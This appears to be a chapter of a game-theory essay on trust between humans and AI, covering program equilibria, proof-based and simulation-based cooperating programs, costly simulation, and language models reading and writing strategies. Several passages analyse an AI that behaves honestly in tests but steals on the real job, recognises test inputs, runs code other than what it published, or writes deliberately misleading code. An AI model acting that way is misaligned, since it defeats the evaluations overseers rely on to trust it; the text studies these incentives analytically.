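If people were equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors, an odds ratio of 2.19 would mean they were right about 60% of the time, and the top of the confidence interval would mean 65%. For cooperation to be worthwhile in the trust game, Alice must hire honest agents more than six times as often as thieves. If she is equally good at recognising both, she must be right more than 85.7% of the time, which requires an odds ratio above 36. Even if she is better at recognising one than the other, the odds ratio must be above 6, and even the original experiment's odds ratio was only 5.5.

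The trust game makes defection unusually tempting, so the experiment's own payoffs provide a fairer test. Suppose a partner cooperates exactly when they predict cooperation, and their predictions are correct with probability p for both cooperators and defectors. Cooperating then averages 2p dollars and defecting averages 3(1 − p) + p, so cooperating earns more if p is above 75%, which is still well above 60%. In the original data, players predicted cooperation from 89% of the partners who cooperated and from 60% of those who defected. If they had all acted on their predictions, a cooperator would have averaged $1.78 and a defector $2.19.

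Alice's own position is slightly better. A predicted cooperator has an 80.7% chance of cooperating, just above the 80% she needs. Students as perceptive as those in 1993 could therefore have hired such a partner at an expected profit of about $900 on a stake of $100,000. A prediction can be accurate enough to act on but still far too weak to make honesty more profitable than stealing for the partner. This comparison assumes that people would behave the same way when they could steal $150,000 as when they could gain an extra dollar, which is doubtful.

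The studies mostly involved strangers who had talked for half an hour or less. Friends might do better, but the evidence is thin and mixed. In one of the earlier replications, the few pairs who already knew each other predicted perfectly, but in the study by Sparks and colleagues that found no accuracy, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, compared with 74.5% expected by chance. It is also unclear whether evolution should have made people good at such predictions, since those who gain by cheating also gain by hiding it. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between reading other people's intentions and manipulating what they believe, which could end in a standoff or leave either ability ahead.

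In Frank's theory, honesty doesn't have to be worthwhile for the money alone, because cheating also brings guilt. With no predictor, guilt would have to feel as bad as losing $125,000 to stop someone from stealing Alice's money. With a predictor that is 60% accurate, an honest disposition earns $15,000 on average, and a dishonest one earns 40% of whatever the theft is worth after subtracting guilt. The honest disposition is then better if guilt feels worse than losing $112,500. Being as readable as the average stranger therefore reduces the guilt needed by only a tenth.

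## Programs that read each other's code

Strangers who have talked for half an hour predict each other's choices correctly about 60% of the time. A program that can read another program's source code might do far better. When Alice tested the AI in a sandbox, only she was making a prediction. But if the AI can also read a program that acts for Alice, each program's choice may depend on its prediction of the other's choice, and it is unclear how either can begin predicting.

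### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses an action in an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Preston McAfee described this setting in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one.

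Write π₁(π₂) for the action that program π₁ chooses after reading π₂. The pair is a program equilibrium if

u₁(π₁(π₂), π₂(π₁)) ≥ u₁(π′(π₂), π₂(π′))

for every program π′ that player 1 could submit instead, and if the same holds for player 2. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the other side's action stays fixed while a player considers alternatives. Here the other side's program stays fixed, but its action can change, because it would be reading π′ instead of π₁.

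McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all found the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. (Programmers can write code that reproduces its own text, so the program has something to compare with the other program.) With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit this program get 2 each. If one of them submits anything else, that player faces a program that defects and gets at most 0, so neither wants to switch.

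The agreement breaks easily. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist, points out that one player might type an extra space. Or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both players meant the same thing, but their programs defect and they get nothing. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on an exact text, but players who write their programs independently probably won't write the same one.

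Looser comparisons of text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Copy tests can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states a folk theorem that Tennenholtz proved. If the rules exclude programs that never finish, a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, with randomization allowed, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can get when the others do their best to hold it down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because a player can always defect, and gets 0 if the other player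 defects too.

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. If the first player cooperates with probability x and the second with probability y, the first gets 3y − x on average and the second gets 3x − y. Any x and y that give both players an average of at least 0 are possible in equilibrium. For example, the first player might always cooperate while the second does so only half the time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. Each program checks whether the other is the agreed program, then cooperates with its own agreed probability if it is and defects if it isn't. The first player gets less than the second, but it can't do better by switching programs, because the second would then defect and leave it with 0 or less.

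The trust game has a similar range of equilibria. Both minimax payoffs are zero, so the possible equilibria include one in which Alice hires and the AI always cooperates (25 each), and one in which it cooperates 80% of the time (nothing for Alice and 50 for Bobble). Bobble's best choice depends on the program Alice submits. If her program hires any AI that offers her a positive expected gain, Bobble should submit one that cooperates just over 80% of the time. If it hires only an AI that always cooperates, Bobble can get 25 by submitting one and nothing otherwise. In that case Alice, too, has made a commitment, which is to refuse slightly profitable deals, and Bobble can read it in her code.

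Reading code also makes lotteries much easier to verify, because a program can find the probability of cooperation in the AI's code instead of estimating it from a long record of past play.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that doesn't depend on matching text. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can express facts about programs because one can encode a program as a number.

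Nobody can exploit FairBot if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, so an opponent can never get the lone defector's payoff of 3. If two FairBots cooperate with each other, then neither owner can get more than 2 by switching programs, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

The two programs do cooperate, but this is much less obvious. The first FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will, and so on. This seems to require an endless proof, in which case both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty a version of the question of what the programs would do. After a few minutes of discussion in small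 groups, about 95% guessed that they would defect.

The two programs, F and G, cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

1. By F's code, if there is a proof that G cooperates, F cooperates. By G's code, if there is a proof that F cooperates, G cooperates.
2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. Then there is a proof that each of them does, so by step 1 both cooperate.
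3. Steps 1 and 2 use nothing except the two programs' code, so the proof system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves the sentence "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system proves "if there is a proof of P, then P", it also proves P. So there is a proof that both cooperate.
5. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

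Löb's theorem applies only to sentences that a proof would make true. Its proof avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if there is a proof of S, then both programs cooperate". Suppose there were a proof of S. The system can check proofs, so it could also prove that a proof of S exists. Combining this with S, it could prove that both programs cooperate, and by step 3 they would. So if there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate. This is S itself, so we have proved S. The system can follow the same reasoning, so a proof of S exists and both programs cooperate.

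Barasz and colleagues show that the two FairBots cooperate even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It needs a stronger set of axioms for the second proof, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that a search for a proof will fail. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. An owner who publishes an unconditional promise may therefore do worse than one whose promise depends on what the other side does. Bobble doesn't face this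 problem in the trust game, because Alice can't take advantage of an AI that always cooperates.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described can't run on a real computer, because its search might never end. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a limited version also works. It checks every possible proof up to k characters long and defects if it finds nothing.

To show this, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs with a limited number of characters. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, such as "both cooperate". Suppose that for all k above some value, the system proves that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then, if f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two limited FairBots, f(k) is k, so they cooperate once their limit is high enough. Below the threshold, they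 may fail to find the proof and defect.

The time it takes to find a proof by searching through strings in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the search order doesn't affect the result. If programmers put the known proof of mutual cooperation first in the list, two FairBots will find it in a fraction of a second.

A limited search favours opponents that are easy to analyse. If a program would cooperate but its code is tangled, FairBot defects because it can't verify the cooperation in time. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

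Even a short program can be hard to verify. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent is one particular program, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with FairBot, but only because its search finds no such proof. To confirm this, FairBot needs a proof that a search through k characters fails, and that proof may itself be longer than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine whether FairBot would cooperate, and traced the difficulty to an open problem about the length of proofs.

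### Cooperative designs that defect

Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues reversed FairBot's default to get a program they call CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It never exploits another program, because it defects only against programs that also defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both find it.

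Another of their programs, DIMCID, is meant to avoid being exploited. It defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects". It defects against copies of itself and against CUPOD.

Critch and colleagues thought that DIMCID would at least cooperate with a program that always cooperates, and left the proof to readers as an easy exercise. Duclaux and colleagues showed that DIMCID defects, exploiting a program that could never have harmed it, even though it was designed to guard against exploitation. In logic, "if I cooperate, the other defects" counts as true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID will defect would therefore be enough to make it defect, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

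Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD with the same limit, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CUPOD. In a proof system that treats the two words alike, the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. Nobody can exploit FairBot, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

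| Programs, with a high enough limit | Outcome |
|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | both cooperate |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | both defect |
| DIMCID and DIMCID | both defect |
| CUPOD and DIMCID | both defect |
| FairBot and CUPOD | FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates |

Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for institutions. Two companies may be working together only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they open their books while each is ready to defect on evidence that the other will, they may cause the breakdown they feared. They would do better to first adopt a rule of cooperating on evidence that the other will cooperate. This is an analogy, since companies don't search through all possible proofs. But the results don't require certainty. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at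 least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 90% if q is 95%.

### Cooperating by simulation

A program could also predict another by running it, but if two programs each start by running the other, neither ever finishes. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with the code of Oesterheld's program as input, and copies what the other program does.

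When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each time a program runs, it has a chance ε of cooperating without running the other, which ends the chain. The chain averages 1/ε programs, or ten if ε is 0.1, and the chance that it goes on forever is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the first, so both players always cooperate, however small ε is.

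A high ε makes it tempting to defect, because the program then often cooperates no matter what the other side does. Suppose the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability x. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. Cooperating costs 1 and brings the other side 3, so the other player's average payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)x) − x = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x

If ε is below 2/3, the other player's payoff increases with x, so that player does best by always cooperating and gets 2. If ε is above 2/3, that player does best by never cooperating and gets 3ε, which is more than 2. Two players can therefore sustain cooperation with any ε above 0 and up to 2/3.

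The chain of simulations works much like a repeated game that has a chance ε of ending after each round. In a repeated game with these payoffs, a player whose partner would respond to any defection by defecting forever has reason to cooperate if its discount factor is at least 1/3. The discount factor corresponds to 1 − ε, so this is the same condition as ε being at most 2/3. Simulation can therefore give players in a single game the same reason to cooperate that repeated play would.

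Unlike FairBot, this program can lose to a program that always defects. It cooperates with probability ε and loses 1 each time it does, so it loses ε on average. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts this loss tenfold but lengthens the average chain from 10 programs to 100. But the program can handle opponents whose code it could never analyse, including neural networks, because it only has to run them.

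With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so it starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that the simulations all stop at the same depth. They prove that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs that leave every player above its minimax. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's copy tests can.

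### Whether different designs cooperate with each other

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot and Oesterheld's simulating program cooperate with each other. This matters because players who pick different robust programs might fail to cooperate, as players with different copy tests do. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. A proof that the simulating program will cooperate would make FairBot cooperate, and so would make both cooperate. Because this implication is itself provable, Löb's theorem shows, as before, that such a proof exists.

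PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector, but the simulating program sometimes cooperates even with such a defector. If PrudentBot is modified slightly to accept proof that the opponent would defect with a probability of at least 1 − ε, it cooperates with the simulating program too. Any two of these programs then form a program equilibrium. The copy test and these programs still defect against each other.

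### What the code commits its owner to

Bobble's spoken promise left it free to steal. In a program game, Bobble makes its choice when it submits the code, so it has no decision left to make once Alice has hired the AI. The owner does all the reasoning in advance, and the program carries out the policy. None of the programs above calculates its own payoff, so none would deviate from its policy to get a higher one.

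The commitment works in a single meeting and covers situations that never arise. When two copy-testing programs meet, neither runs its instruction to defect, but each can read that instruction in the other, and it keeps both owners from switching programs. A record of past play would contain only cooperation. If the chain store had to publish the program that runs its stores, its rivals could see whether the program would start a price war. If it would, the threat would be credible even though the chain would lose money by carrying it out.

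### Whether the published program is the one that acts

All of this assumes that the code the other side reads is the code that runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always deviate undetectably to any action, the program game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides then defect, and Bobble gains nothing by showing Alice its code if it can secretly run something else.

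Testing the program doesn't fully solve this, because a program can cooperate on every test input and steal on another. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real interaction. Even harmless source code may not be enough. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source.

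One solution is for both players to hand their programs to a machine that neither controls. Smart contracts, programs that a network of computers runs exactly as published, come close to this. Another solution is to use a processor that signs a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded, which Alice can compare with the code she read. She would then have to trust the processor's maker instead of Bobble. Either method covers only what the program contains, so if the AI leaves each decision to a server that Bobble controls, Alice has verified very little.

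Bobble might also run the right program at first and replace it after Alice has read it. Replacing it before she reads it does her no harm, because she would read the new version. Replacing it with a thief after she has read it would gain Bobble 125. Preventing this requires one of Schelling's methods, such as Bobble giving up the power to change the program or accepting a large enough penalty for changing it. Such a penalty is much easier to enforce for code than for conduct, because a court can easily tell whether two files are the same.

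### Which equilibrium the players reach

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than defect too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The folk theorem shows that many lopsided outcomes are also equilibria, and it doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will choose.

Duclaux and colleagues looked for likely outcomes when two players choose from a library of eight programs, which included FairBot, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They found three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate and each gets a payoff of 2. In the second, they choose among several programs at random, both cooperate 11 times in 18, and each gets 1.5 on average. In the third, both always defect.

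Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. With the eight programs, every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. With a larger library of ten, 97.5% did. Some of the outcomes in the library depend on unsolved problems about the length of proofs, and when they assumed the opposite answers, 95.9% of populations with the eight programs ended in full cooperation. These results make mutual defection look fragile, at least where FairBot is available from the start. FairBot appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium they found, with a probability of at least one in nine. Real owners might never think of writing FairBot, and a different library could produce different results.

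### Language models as readers and writers of code

For decades, almost all work on program games was about programs that researchers had written by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read such programs and write their own.

The reading test used 239 strategies from a public library for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read the code of each one and had to say whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop models from recognising famous strategies, one version of the test left out comments and class names, and another replaced every name with a meaningless string.

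| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to reason first | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, asked to reason first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Removing the names made little difference to the best models, so they were probably following the logic of the code rather than recalling it. They did worse on strategies that randomise.

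Accuracy around this level could be enough to support cooperation. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff in this Prisoner's Dilemma if the reader is right more than two thirds of the time, by the same calculation as for the students who predicted their partners' choices. The trust game's threshold of 85.7% is within the range of o4-mini's scores. But nobody had written the strategies in the library to mislead a reader. A company that wanted to hide a theft would choose code that models misread, and accuracy on such code could be much lower. These models are all more than a year old, though, and newer ones may read code better.

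In the writing test, agents based on the model Kimi K2 played each other in pairs. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma or a more complex game about collecting coins on a grid. Each program could read the other's code while running. From the second stage on, each agent also saw its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

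The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that regularly wrote code designed to mislead, but they didn't do much better than those opponents. All three kinds of agent earned the most against cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other two kinds.

The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat, which needs only the history of play. The agents that wrote the programs now did part of the reading and were still adapting to their opponents. A second model that judged the programs classed only 9.9% of later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But once there was a history to learn from, the programs themselves mostly relied on past play, even though they could have inspected each other's code.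 The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what such agents would do if they met only once.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate evolution among the three kinds of agent. In the coin game, the pure payoff-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive agents. They call the results approximate program equilibria, which is generous, because a program equilibrium has to hold up against every program a player could submit, and they compared only three sets of instructions given to one model.

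Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had language models write programs in response to an opponent's code, then revise them repeatedly using the payoffs and software test results. They report success in several coordination games and in a game about gathering food together. Players in such games mostly want the same outcome, so they have little temptation to break a commitment.

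Language models can also help with the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. Their code runs to about 159,000 lines, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. Nobody has to trust the agents, because Lean rejects any proof that contains a mistake. Similarly, a program like FairBot could accept proofs from an untrusted author, even its opponent, and would then have to check a proof rather than search for one.

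## When a costly or partial model is enough

In the program games above, each side could read all of the other's code for free. In practice, Alice will probably have to pay somebody to examine Bobble's AI, and she may learn only part of what she wants to know. Bobble knows this, so the test's price and gaps affect how much reason Bobble has to be honest.

### Paying for a test

Kovařík and colleagues suppose that a programmer charges Alice $7,000 to run the AI in the sandbox. The test always shows what the AI will do, and the AI cannot tell it from the real job. Alice can now walk out, hire the AI untested, or pay for the test and hire only if the AI cooperates in it. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

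| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice hires untested | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice tests first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has an equilibrium with testing, in which Alice and the AI, Bobble, both randomise. Alice would earn 18 and Bobble 25 if she always tested and it always cooperated, but those strategies are not an equilibrium. If Bobble always cooperates, Alice can save the fee by hiring it untested, and once she stops testing, Bobble earns more by stealing.

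Let d be the probability that the AI defects. Alice expects 25(1 − d) − 100d if she hires it untested, and 25(1 − d) − 7 if she tests it first. She is willing to do either only if these are equal, which requires

100d = 7

so the AI defects 7% of the time. Now let s be the probability that Alice tests. She hires an honest AI whether or not she tests it, so cooperating earns Bobble 25. She hires a thief only if she skips the test, so stealing earns 150(1 − s). Bobble is indifferent when s is 5/6.

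On average Alice gains 16.25 and Bobble gains 25, whereas both got nothing without the test. The AI robs her in about 1.2% of meetings (7% × 1/6). She hires every honest AI and one thief in six, the same ratio that made honesty and theft equally profitable when her predictor was inaccurate. This test never errs, but Alice sometimes skips it, which helps a thief as much as an error would.

### What the test is worth to Alice

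Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulation as what the simulating player could earn by always learning the other's action first, minus what it could earn by its best choice without learning it:

VoI = Σ π(b) maxₐ u(a, b) − maxₐ Σ π(b) u(a, b)

where π(b) is the probability that the simulated player takes action b, and u(a, b) is the simulating player's payoff from answering with action a. For Alice this is

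25(1 − d) − max(25 − 125d, 0)

If the probability d that the AI steals is at most 20%, Alice would hire it without the test, so the test is worth 100d because it saves her from a loss of 100 with probability d. If d is higher, she would walk out without the test, so the test is worth 25(1 − d) because it might reveal an honest AI. The value peaks at 20, or $20,000, when d is 20%, so Alice would pay at most that much for the test, whatever Bobble does.

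When a player simulates only some of the time, the information from simulating must be worth exactly what it costs. So a test that costs anything can't make Bobble completely honest, because Alice has a reason to pay for it only if Bobble might still steal.

The test also doesn't remove the old equilibrium in which Alice walks out. If she is sure the AI will steal, she would learn nothing from a test, so she leaves without one and Bobble has no reason to change the AI. At a price of $7,000, this outcome is stable as long as the AI would steal at least 72% of the time.

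### Why a cheaper test doesn't mean more testing

The same calculation for other prices gives the following results for the equilibrium with testing:

| Price of the test | AI defects | Alice tests | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |

Above $20,000 this equilibrium disappears and Alice walks out.

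As the price of the test falls, Bobble steals less often, but Alice doesn't test more often. Her rate of testing has to keep Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft, and that rate doesn't depend on the price because Bobble doesn't pay for the test. If she tested more than five times in six, Bobble would always cooperate and she would be wasting her money. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that as the cost changes, the simulating player's strategy stays constant and the simulated player's strategy changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly, as it does here at $20,000.

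When the test is free, the AI always cooperates and Alice always hires it, provided she still tests at least five times in six. The equilibrium in which the AI always steals also remains, because Alice gains nothing by testing an AI that is certain to steal, even for free. That equilibrium disappears if somebody pays Alice any amount to test, because she then always does. Bobble, the simulated party, can then count on her seeing the AI's action and responding to it. This makes Bobble the leader, as if it had committed first, and it earns the Stackelberg payoff of 25.

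Such a subsidy may be hard to arrange because Alice would be tempted to keep the money and test carelessly, as Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*.

Leading can also benefit the simulated party at the simulator's expense. Kovařík and colleagues' first paper has this example, in which the row player can simulate the column player:

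| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player earns 1 more by choosing Left, whatever the row player does. The row player responds with Down and gets 2. If the row player always simulates first, the column player can choose Right, because the row player's best response is then Up. This raises the column player's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the row player's from 2 to 1. The row player therefore does worse with free simulation than with none.

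Simulation is more reliably useful when a lack of trust is the only obstacle. Kovařík and colleagues study games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action. They prove that, apart from some cases with ties, allowing simulation always adds an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that simulating takes little enough from the simulator's payoff. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator.

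### A game in which simulation harms both sides

Suppose one entrepreneur invites another to join a startup. If the second accepts, the business succeeds and each gains 100. The second then puts the profit in an account and chooses a four-letter password. The first can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. If the guess is correct, the first gets 200 and the second gets −10. If it is wrong, the first goes to jail and gets −999, while the second gets 123.

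There are 456,976 possible passwords, so nobody would try to guess. But if the first entrepreneur can cheaply simulate the second, the simulation will produce the password, and stealing then pays 200 minus the cost of the simulation. The second foresees this and declines the invitation, so neither gets the 100. Both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use. Alice wants to predict whether Bobble's AI will keep its promise, but a simulation that reveals this may also reveal secrets the deal's safety depends on.

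### When the AI can randomise unpredictably

The results so far assume that the sandbox reproduces even the AI's coin flips. An AI is harder to predict if it has a source of randomness that Alice cannot copy. If it chooses among rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, she can learn the three probabilities but not the next move. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) show that such randomness can make simulation useless in the trust game.

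Suppose Alice can test the AI for $7,000, and Bobble plans to submit one that always cooperates. Alice would still hire an AI that cooperates 99% of the time, so Bobble could submit that instead, and then keep lowering the rate. Alice needs a rate of 85.6% to recover her fee, but she has already paid it when she sees the result, so she will hire any AI that cooperates at least 80% of the time. Bobble therefore never submits an AI with a rate above 80%. At that rate, hiring the AI earns Alice nothing on average, so she would lose the whole fee by testing. She stops testing, the AI steals, and she walks out.

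If Alice could learn the odds for free, Bobble could earn nearly 50 with such a lottery, as we saw at the start. If she has to pay even one dollar, both sides earn nothing. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, letting the simulator pay to learn the simulated player's odds never adds an equilibrium that is better for both.

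The argument depends on Alice accepting any deal that is profitable once she has paid the fee. If she could bind herself to hire only AIs that cooperate at least 90% of the time, she would gain 12.5 from each one and could afford the fee. Kovařík and colleagues rule out such a commitment by assuming that a player who simulates always best-responds to the result. In the earlier paper, they acknowledge that this assumption limits their results.

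Alice can also do better without binding herself if she has a safer way to deal with Bobble. In their example she has three options, shown here as columns, again with her payoff first:

| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| AI defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

The AI cannot tell full trust from partial trust. If it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust, which earns Bobble much less. Bobble therefore has a reason not to let the rate fall below 88%. At that rate, full trust earns Alice about 5.9, enough to cover the test's cost of 2.

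In equilibrium, Bobble submits the 88% AI most of the time and an outright thief 8% of the time. Alice tests in 31% of cases, and then fully trusts the 88% AI or walks out on the thief. In the other cases she gives partial trust without testing. Alice averages about 3.4 after the fee, and Bobble about 17.2. In the simple trust game, Bobble could lower the cooperation rate until Alice was about to leave with nothing. Here it has to stop while she is still making a profit, because otherwise she would switch to partial trust.

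Randomness also solves the password problem. If the second entrepreneur generates the password at random, a simulation reveals only that every password is equally likely, and the two can safely work together. Unpredictability therefore helps in some games and hurts in others. Kovařík and colleagues show that there is probably no efficient general method for deciding whether simulation improves a given game.

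### A belief in place of the code

Alice may be unable to buy a full test at any price. She might know only which company trained the AI, or how it responded to a few questions. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases with a program game in which each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its code. The belief is a list of programs that the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines this belief from the program that the other player actually submitted.

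If the map always assigns probability 1 to the true program, the game is equivalent to the one with readable code. If it produces the same belief for every program, the players can't respond to each other's programs, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary game.

Between these extremes, a player's incentives depend on which changes to its program would alter the belief that the other side receives. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program π it might submit, every belief μ its program might receive and every action x, some program ρ meets two conditions:

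- the opponent receives the same belief about ρ as about π;
- ρ takes action x when it receives the belief μ.

By the theorem discussed earlier, if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game.

To see why, suppose that two programs form an equilibrium in which Alice's program takes action a and Bobble's takes action b, but Bobble would earn more from some other action x against a. Some program that Alice's program cannot distinguish from Bobble's original one takes x. If Bobble submits it instead, Alice's program receives the same belief and still takes a, so Bobble earns more. That cannot happen in an equilibrium, so b must be a best response to a. The same argument shows that a is a best response to b.

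Conversely, any pure Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs. If each player's program always takes that player's equilibrium action, neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other program won't react to the change.

The first half of the proof applies to each player separately, so it holds in the trust game even if only Bobble has undetectable deviations. Bobble's AI must then best-respond to Alice's action in any equilibrium where nobody randomises. The AI would steal if Alice hired it, so she walks out. Bobble would gain by giving up its ability to change the AI undetected.

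Undetectable deviations in this sense are a demanding condition, because every belief must be compatible with at least as many programs as there are actions. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four different beliefs. But a signal that fails this condition may still not support cooperation. Alice might be able to tell dozens of kinds of AI apart but not an honest one from a thief that resembles it.

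### Black-box tests

Suppose Alice can't read the AI's code but can give it test inputs and watch what it does. If the AI can tell the real job from every test, the tests can't show whether it would steal on the job, so passing them gives her no reason to trust it.

In a less extreme case, the AI recognises only some tests. Suppose Bobble builds a thief that recognises a share r of tests, behaves honestly in those, and always recognises a real job. If Alice tests every AI once, the thief earns 150r on average and an honest AI earns 25. Theft is therefore more profitable than honesty if the thief recognises more than one test in six.

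More tests can help. A thief that recognises each test with 90% probability, independently of the others, has only a 15% chance of passing all 18, which makes honesty slightly more profitable. But if the same clue, such as an account with no earlier transactions, reveals every test, a thief that recognises one will recognise them all, and Alice will learn nothing more from tests after the first.

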